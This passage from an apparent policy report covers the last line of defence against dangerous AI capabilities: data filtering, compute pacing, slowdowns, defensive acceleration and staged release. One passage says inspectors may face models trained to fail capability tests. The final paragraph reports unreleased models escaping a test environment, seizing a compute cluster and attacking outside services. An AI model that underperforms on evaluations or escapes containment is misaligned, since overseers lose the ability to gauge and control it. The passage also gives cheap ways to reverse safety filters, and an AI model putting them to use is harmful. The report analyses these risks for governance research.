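The filtered models were also unusually hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, and the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, *circuit breaking*, disrupts how a trained model processes a topic. It stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

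This is still a low barrier in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing time. Collecting the text may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's questions and documents, which are deliberately harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

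Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing behavior. Models can still produce abusive text after developers remove abusive material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness needs no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning about a virus but would do little to stop it from lying in a negotiation.

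### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's published results show a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the text lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the model had gained from knowledge, or a third. Scores in general knowledge, science and programming didn't fall significantly.

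Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial examples, and a large language model given written instructions did best. When they used it as a second check in filtering real training data, WMDP scores rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

An Anthropic employee has since explained why the company decided against relying on filtering training data to limit models' help with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most directly relevant text had a fairly small effect. Removing enough to make models unhelpful for weapons work would probably have cut so much biology and chemistry that they became much less useful to scientists. The employee gave no figures, so the explanation is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance*. The two may not conflict, since a filter that reduces a small model to guessing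 on factual questions could leave a leading model with plenty of useful general biology.

Some developers haven't yet tried to filter hazardous knowledge specifically. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filters for sexually explicit and personal material but defers detection of individual harms to future training runs, even though Beam scored among the best models on virology questions.

### How filtering changes with model size

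Experiments in 2026 found that larger models needed more help from the missing documents than smaller ones did, even though larger models are better at inference. This was true at least among models much smaller than the leading ones.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. At the rate training computation has grown since 2017, it takes about 4.6 years to increase 7,000-fold and about 1.8 years to increase 30-fold. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly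 worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the missing subjects, but the gap on other subjects hardly widened. The researchers think a small model learns mostly the general structure of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model also learns details of virology, which it can't learn from text on other subjects.

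Both studies used models smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, and the evidence from larger models is less encouraging. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the larger of which has about 120 billion parameters. The details of the filter may matter more than the size of the model, but outsiders can't tell because developers rarely publish how much they removed. Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a niche topic within one, which fits Anthropic's difficulty with narrow filters.

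Data filtering also works less well when labels are missing or wrong. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, a filtered model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model that was 85% of the way through training. They propose instead adding a small removable module for each sensitive subject and steering what the model learns about that subject into it. With half the labels missing, deleting the module left the model predicting such text only as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also found that labelling errors do less harm when knowledge is confined to removable parts than when data is filtered.

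A developer could delete the virology module from the public version of a model and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used the method in any production model. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Cybersecurity is a likely example, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge.

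### Missing viruses in biological models

Training data for biological design models is easier to filter, since genetic databases already record which organism each sequence came from. The genome model Evo 2 learned from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

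*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that training Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 human-infecting viruses made it better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen. The model also gained some ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, though the added sequences included none from that virus. Given one variant that evades immunity and one that doesn't, it would rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody has trained Evo 2 on unfiltered data for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the ability lost to filtering came back.

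Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with smaller models of proteins. They trained versions with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. These are the improvements in the correlation with laboratory measurements between the smallest and largest models:

| Training data | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
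|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Viral proteins removed | +0.071 | +0.231 |

Increasing model size improved skill with viral proteins only 36% as much without viral data as with it (95% interval 13% to 60%), but improved skill with other proteins just as much. In the threshold model, the filter reduced b, the amount by which the skill rises with general capability. If the same ratio held for a language model whose dangerous ability was 10 points below its threshold, general capability would have to rise by about 28 points instead of 10. That would take two years at the current rate instead of about nine months. This calculation is only an illustration, because proteins are not text, but the protein result is the most direct evidence that a developer can weaken co-movement by choosing the data.

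The skill also depended on which viruses were in the data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, models got worse at those families and stayed about the same at most others. But one family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the total decline, and each model was trained only once. None of the tests measured the ability to cause harm.

Further training on the missing families restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers who publish a model can't rely on filtering alone, and may also need to control access to the model or the data.

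### Looking up what training left out

A model doesn't need to remember a fact that it can read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave models a passage containing the answer to each. Models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, made models worse at using such passages, but no safeguard withstood the combination of further training and supplied passages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that online search can give a model abilities its developers kept out of training.

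O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can search for the information could read it without the model's help. The model therefore adds little when the information is a single fact on an easily found page, but it adds more when the facts are spread over hundreds of technical papers, because a capable model can find and combine them much faster than a beginner could. If the model can search, its general capability can make up fairly well for public information missing from its training data. Filtering that data offers the most protection when the information is also hard to find.

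### Practical knowledge and experiments

Scientists learn some laboratory skills only through practice. A scientist may know from the look of a culture that something has gone wrong without being able to explain how they know. A model can't retrieve this kind of knowledge from a database, though it may infer some of it from videos and from written accounts of failed experiments. Leading models already beat most virologists at solving written laboratory problems, but in the 2026 trial, access to models didn't increase the share of novices who finished the core tasks.

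Experiments can replace unwritten knowledge, but they take time. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds, each with a week of planning and three weeks in the laboratory. A model that plans instantly cuts the total from 80 weeks to 60, which is the most that faster planning can save. If the model also designs experiments so well that ten rounds are enough, the project takes 30 weeks. General capability therefore saves a good deal of time, but the three weeks of laboratory work in each round still set a minimum.

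This limit hardly affects cyberattacks because software tests run so much faster. A better model also can't always get around a shortage of materials. It may suggest a cheaper substitute or a different supplier, but it can't provide a sample that its user has no way to obtain.

Classified information combines several of these problems. The physics behind a secret weapon design may be public, so a capable enough model could work out part of the design. Checking the result could still require rare materials and facilities that only governments have. Secrets that depend on someone's choice, such as a code or a submarine's location, are much harder to infer.

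### What forecasters need to know

Recent news is the information forecasters most often lack, and search supplies most of it, as the Bridgewater system's results on market questions showed. Few improvements to the model itself would help as much.

A forecasting model can't look up a president's private intentions, or the number of cases in a country that hides an epidemic. A strong model may infer something about them from published pictures of troop movements or crowded hospital car parks. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, because the people involved haven't decided what to do. Forecasts can therefore be much more accurate for next month's inflation figures than for a surprise attack, however strong the model is.

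### What negotiators keep to themselves

Negotiators have reasons to hide what a mediator needs to know. In the earlier house sale, the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000. Suppose an AI mediator asks each for their limit and sets the price halfway between the answers. If both are honest, the price is $230,000 and each gains $5,000. If only the seller lies, claiming a limit of $233,000, the price rises to $234,000 and the seller gains $9,000. If the buyer also lies, claiming a limit of $227,000, no price satisfies both stated limits, and they lose the $10,000 they would have gained between them.

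Greater intelligence alone doesn't let a mediator find every worthwhile deal when both sides keep their limits secret. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade in this situation if taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises the deal. An AI system can still do better than a poor negotiator by asking good questions and learning from refused offers. It could also let both sides reveal their limits to a program that reports only whether a deal is possible. This might make them less afraid of disclosure, although each would still have a reason to exaggerate.

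Hidden facts also held back Claude Opus 4.7 in the tests against a simulated negotiator, though part of its difficulty was acting under uncertainty, which further progress could fix. In real treaty negotiations, unlike in the simulation, a government may not know its own preferences until its ministries and legislature have argued about them, so before then there are no settled preferences for anyone to infer.

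### What treaty inspectors need

Verification depends on access more than any other coordination ability. Suppose a country has 200 buildings where it could hide a forbidden project, uses one of them, and lets inspectors visit ten. If the inspectors choose at random, they have a 5% chance of visiting the right one. An AI system that recognises every violation on sight doesn't change that figure. If the system can use satellite pictures to rule out 160 buildings, the chance rises to 25%. To raise it much further, the inspectors need more visits, more sensors or a tip from someone inside.

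Both countries also have to trust the inspector. The inspected country will worry that the system is leaking military secrets, and the other will worry that somebody has tampered with it. A more capable system doesn't settle either worry and may make both worse, since it could be better at concealing what it does. Engineers can build a system that reveals only whether a country complied, but the two governments still have to agree on who builds it and who may examine it.

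### Which abilities the shortages slow most

The table gives a rough judgement for each ability. The entries for practical knowledge and access have much less evidence behind them than those for filtered facts.

| Ability | Main shortages | Can a more capable model make up for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | Private code, access to some networks | Mostly, by testing and searching |
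| Building a biological weapon | Practical skill, laboratory, materials, filtered facts | Partly, and slowly |
| Forecasting public events | Recent news | Mostly, by searching |
| Forecasting secret decisions | Private intentions | Only a little |
| Negotiating a treaty | True preferences, authority to agree | Partly, by asking and inferring |
| Verifying a treaty | Inspection data, access, trust | Very little |

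Shortages of data and access probably slow negotiation and verification more than cyberattacks, so treaties may come too late to restrain those attacks. In biology, the limits on harmful and helpful uses are more even. An attacker has to obtain materials and learn physical skills, while an inspector has to wait for a government's permission, and either could take years whatever the model's general level. Of the helpful abilities, forecasting outbreaks from public data is the least limited, so it has the best chance of becoming useful before help with biological weapons does.

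Attackers and treaty inspectors also differ in whose cooperation they need. An attacker can sometimes steal data or work in secret, and needs only one route that works, while a treaty inspector needs the consent of the country most likely to object. But governments can give inspectors access by signing an agreement, without waiting for a better model, whereas the attacker's shortage of materials lasts as long as suppliers and laboratories keep control of them.

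## Whether deliberate effort can change the order

Developers and governments can push a helpful ability forward or hold a dangerous one back. Either effort has to favor the helpful ability over the dangerous one, and the resulting advantage has to last until someone can use it.

Spillover can make an effort to change the order fail. If a new dataset raises a model's forecasting score by 8 points, it might also raise its score for helping with weapons by 4, because some of the skill carries over. In the earlier example, the dangerous ability was 5 points closer to its threshold than the helpful one. The dataset closes only 4 points of that gap, so the dangerous ability still comes first, and at 14 points a year it comes more than three months sooner than it would have without the dataset.

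### Speeding up helpful tools

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's case for speeding up coordination tools, don't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools fairly soon after they become possible. Extra effort might gain a few weeks or months for tools that are obviously profitable or in fashion, and many months or even years for tools that are neglected or held up by something other than AI. They think a small gain could be enough to reverse the order of two abilities. It could also leave time to build whatever depends on the helpful one, such as a monitoring network that needs a good outbreak forecaster.

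They consider learning algorithms and most model designs too general to favour one application, so their proposals focus on other inputs, including data and benchmarks for scoring performance. A good benchmark gives developers a target and often lets a model practise automatically. They prefer benchmarks that improve the chosen skill and little else, though they accept some spillover.

Forecasting questions pass the test well. Mantic found that good ones are scarce, so more of them would help, and they would teach an attacker little about viruses or exploits. They would also remain useful when a new model came out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting researchers' working notes to speed up automation in a chosen field. Doing this in biology would be much riskier, because the notes would contain some of the practical knowledge that novices lack. A negotiation benchmark would be safer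 if it rewarded joint surplus rather than one party's share, since rewarding share could lead developers to train models to exploit weaker parties.

Scaffolding can only partly change which abilities arrive first, because components built for forecasting help forecasters, but general-purpose components also help attackers. Scaffolding also goes out of date. Forethought argues that a temporary gain is still worth having if it comes at a critical time, or if the improved system produces data that later systems can learn from.

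Computing power will matter more as AI systems take over research, because a company will then be able to change its priorities by moving compute from one project to another. A small shift may be enough. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives an example of the breakdown a company might publish, with 64% of its compute going to research that makes models more capable, 19% to customers and 4% to other research. Moving 2 percentage points from capability research to other research would increase other research by half and cut capability research by only 3%.

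In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used an economic model to compare taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If the compute comes from customers, new capabilities still arrive on their original dates, but people know more about safety by then. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety research more time but leaves people exposed to each level of danger for longer. In the baseline case, taking compute from customers early on reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research reduced the probability by less than about one additional percentage point.

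These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are weak evidence about the real effect. But the model shows how a company could change the relative timing of two things without slowing AI in general. Gan also found that committing a fixed share of compute early, before anyone knows how well the safety technology will work, has little downside unless spillover from the safety work advances capability too. Extra compute may also do little to improve forecasting, because repeated forecasts from one model share most of their errors.

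Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's remaining proposal is to remove obstacles to adoption by building better interfaces, earning users' trust, adding privacy protections or preparing institutions to use a tool as soon as it works. Suppose a health ministry needs 12 months to start using an outbreak forecaster, while an attacker needs one month to start using a new model. The forecaster must then exist 11 months before the dangerous ability for both to come into use at the same time. If preparation cuts the ministry's delay to three months, the ministry gains nine months, as much as Metaculus estimated for good scaffolding, and the preparation hardly helps the attacker.

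### Markets, new models and spillover

In its appendices, Forethought discusses several ways such efforts could be futile. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity funds a tool, companies may spend less on it themselves, so that the total hardly changes. AI may also later make the same work so cheap that doing it early gained little.

Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough. Funders can also choose tools that companies have little reason to build, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. A successful demonstration might attract companies to a neglected field.

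This reply is more convincing for some coordination abilities than for others. Forecasting has already attracted an investment firm's AI lab and several start-ups, so paying for one more general forecaster may add little. Long-range epidemic warnings are a better choice, since existing systems are mostly good at short-term questions. Treaty verification is more neglected, but investing in better software would do little about its main problem, which is limited access to sites.

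New models could also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought recommends aiming for near-term gains and favoring good datasets over scaffolding built for one model. The record in forecasting supports this advice, since fine-tuned specialist models have stayed competitive when their makers applied the same data and methods to newer models.

The most serious objection is that speeding up a helpful tool could speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks automated negotiation would do this very little. It might create some excitement and attract investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Tools that automate research are more likely to speed up AI in general. For those, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the preparation people would have done if AI had advanced more slowly.

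Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues against ignoring spillover, because markets are not efficient enough to assume that someone else would soon have made the same general advance. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt rely on the same inefficiency when they argue that extra effort can bring helpful tools forward. Anyone who accepts their argument should therefore count spillover as a real drawback, unless many more people are already working on the general advance than on the tool.

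### Restricting some large training runs

The philosopher William MacAskill combines subsidies with restrictions in a Forethought note on international AI projects, which he presents as unfinished. Most plans for such a project would give it a monopoly on all training above a set amount of computation. He objects that this would block the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous ones.

Under his plan, the monopoly would cover only training runs that were above the limit and aimed at a forbidden ability. The forbidden abilities are automating machine-learning research or chip design, and producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He worries most about AI research because he expects that fully automating it would make progress so fast that people would have little time to respond to anything else. Governments would support helpful abilities through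 grants, prizes or *advance market commitments*, which are promises to buy access to a system once it reaches a certain standard.

MacAskill thinks governments could enforce the restrictions because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test a model at regular intervals during training, or work inside the company. A company would have less reason to cheat because it could earn plenty of money legally and cheating would risk its right to train models.

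His own first doubt is whether the rules would cover every dangerous ability. Codebreaking is hard to separate from useful abilities because mathematicians also want much of the skill behind Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK. AI research is at least as hard to separate, because much of it is ordinary programming. A law based on a company's aims would allow a training run meant to produce a better programmer, while one based on results might forbid nearly every leading general model.

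The restrictions might do less harm to helpful systems than this suggests. Mantic built a very good forecaster from a model of modest general capability, so a company might be able to do the same below the limit. But Mantic trained it partly on forecasts from frontier models, which somebody would still have to build.

MacAskill's second worry is that other people could fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. This is a serious problem for models with downloadable weights. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars making an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Thousands of people could afford that, so watching a handful of companies would no longer be enough. Fine-tuning doesn't always work, and when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous, the model fell short of the company's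 "High" level. But a regulator relying on MacAskill's plan would probably have to stop companies from publishing the weights of their strongest permitted models.

Defining the forbidden ability is also a problem. MacAskill compares it to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law describes every form of it. A reader of the note asked where the bright line would be for AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. The fraud comparison is only partly reassuring, because courts usually judge fraud after it has happened. Inspectors would have to recognise a dangerous ability before anyone used it, relying on tests that a company might train its model to fail.

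AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says inspectors could probably catch such cheating, for example by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks to reveal what it can do. It also proposes rules that depend less on judging abilities. One would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Another would require them to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code. Inspectors wouldn't need to decide whether a project concerned safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would be sharing the improvements with its competitors. Requiring too much openness might make the research less useful, though, since companies would keep their best methods out of it.

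### Slowing progress in general

Nielsen doubts that anyone can separate the good uses of deep scientific understanding from the bad ones, writing that "benefits and threats are intrinsically linked." For example, gene therapists need viruses that can enter human cells and avoid the immune system, so a model that helps them design one could also help an attacker. If the same is true of AI abilities in general, the remaining ways to gain time are to slow progress on all of them or to strengthen defences.

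In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns against treating AI capability as one-dimensional. Narrow or less independent systems, he argues, might provide many of the same benefits as more dangerous ones. But he expects people who give up the dangerous systems to lose more than advocates of this approach hope. He also wants governments to be able to slow AI development if safety requires it.

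AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario, the United States and China jointly postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it creates. The plan would also spread existing AI widely while the most advanced AI improves slowly, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

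In the threshold model, slowing every ability equally doesn't change the order in which they arrive, but it helps protective work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as negotiating a treaty, testing a vaccine or preparing a dataset. A slowdown therefore helps only if that work continues. If developers also stop building forecasting tools, the dangerous ability may arrive as far ahead of the helpful one as before.

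The plan from IFP, an American think tank, tries to keep protective work going. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP would set limits on the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that reached a limit would have reasons to move people and compute to spreading existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Under this plan, AI might still progress much faster than it does today.

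The length of a delay depends partly on how closely progress follows computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth of METR's time horizon as proportional to the growth of compute. Under this assumption, if the time horizon now doubles every four months, halving the growth rate of compute would make each doubling take eight months. The model rules out the runaway acceleration from software alone that MacAskill fears.

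Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay such an acceleration by a year. A simple check gives a similar delay of about nine months, since cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. This assumes total compute grows as fast as training computation has since 2017. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to arrange a more lasting agreement.

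One country acting alone probably can't gain much more than that. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped, China would catch up in about a year. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about how far a slowdown would set the United States back, because the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. An international agreement could last for years or decades, but compute that countries held back from research could accumulate. If the agreement then collapsed, progress might become very fast, leaving little time to finish protective work.

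Forethought prefers speeding up good tools because one group can do so without anyone's permission, whereas a slowdown fails if others carry on. Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate this difficulty. Suppose a country believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if it races, 60% if it lets a rival win, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, racing too looks better than losing. But if the rival waits, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so waiting can be in the country's own interest. Such restraint works only if both governments take the danger seriously and can tell what the other is doing.

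Delay would also postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and reduce other threats to civilisation. Using rough figures for the losses from waiting, Carlsmith calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this reduction is achievable for at least a few years. He is more worried that an international system strong enough to enforce a slowdown would concentrate power.

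People who agree on the need to slow down still disagree about how much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh (*AI: Pacing 2.0*, 2026) reports that Anthropic already has its own 14-day version. But Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to reach an international deal.

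Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that nearly all limits short of switching off the chips depend on auditors checking how companies use their compute, since a company could otherwise break the rules on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen's longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) argues that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An error of 6 percentage points would be tolerable for a 15% cap. But AI Futures Project also suggests reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave only 5% for capability research, less than the error.

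### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours strengthening defences. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he calls this d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. Defences such as cleaner indoor air or better-secured software make an attack harder no matter who builds the best model. In the threshold model, they raise the level of ability an attacker needs.

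Buterin warns that "we can't just accelerate the good", as quoted by Bitcoinist. Coinlive reports that, besides defence, he proposes legal liability for the people who use, deploy and build AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial computing hardware.

Advocates of defence can also argue from the tendency of abilities to rise together. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin criticises the AI Futures Project's first scenario, in which AI destroys humanity, because the AI's destructive powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, AI has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If abilities do rise together, people in that world should have much better defences too. Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today.

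Nielsen also sees the main weakness in deployment. Discoveries can come as fast as AI allows, but defending against a new threat often requires action by a whole society, which can act only as fast as its institutions allow. Even if the attack and the defence become possible on the same day, the attack may be ready much sooner.

Nielsen still thinks defence is worth the expense, and he compares it to fire safety. Countries use safer materials, alarms and building codes rather than trying to make matches that can't start dangerous fires, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this. He notes that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, so a society that feared engineered diseases enough could protect many of its buildings. But construction would take years, so it would have to start long before the danger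 was obvious. *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* proposes that AI developers decide in advance how much of their AI labour to devote to defence, which could speed up the design work, though not necessarily the construction.

### Who gets an ability first

Even when two abilities arrive together, people can decide who may use them first. Anthropic did this with its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws, which is useful to both defenders and attackers, so no separate helpful ability could have come first. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations early access to the model.

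The head start lasted about five months at most, because by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits. That may be enough time to find and fix many flaws, but a fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose defenders take two months to find and fix a flaw, which leaves three months before attackers catch up. If a third of the users who still lack the update install it each month, about 30% are still exposed after those three months, compared with 12.5% if half install it each month. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed.

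A staged release can therefore achieve some of what sequencing is meant to achieve without separating two abilities. It works best when defenders can finish their task quickly. In biology, a few months of early access might help researchers improve screening, but would rarely be enough time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Restricting a general model to a chosen group may be the safest way to limit exploits, but it also keeps the model's helpful abilities from most people, including officials and mediators who could use it for forecasting and negotiation. Developers can withhold less by blocking particular requests instead, but Nielsen points out that people can remove such safeguards cheaply once the weights are public.

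Withholding models from the public can also concentrate power. IFP warns that a company could gain a large advantage if its internal models were much better than anything others could use. AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would counter this risk, because the public would often get a new model before the company could use it for AI research.

Limits on public access also don't restrict what a model does inside the company. In July 2026, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.
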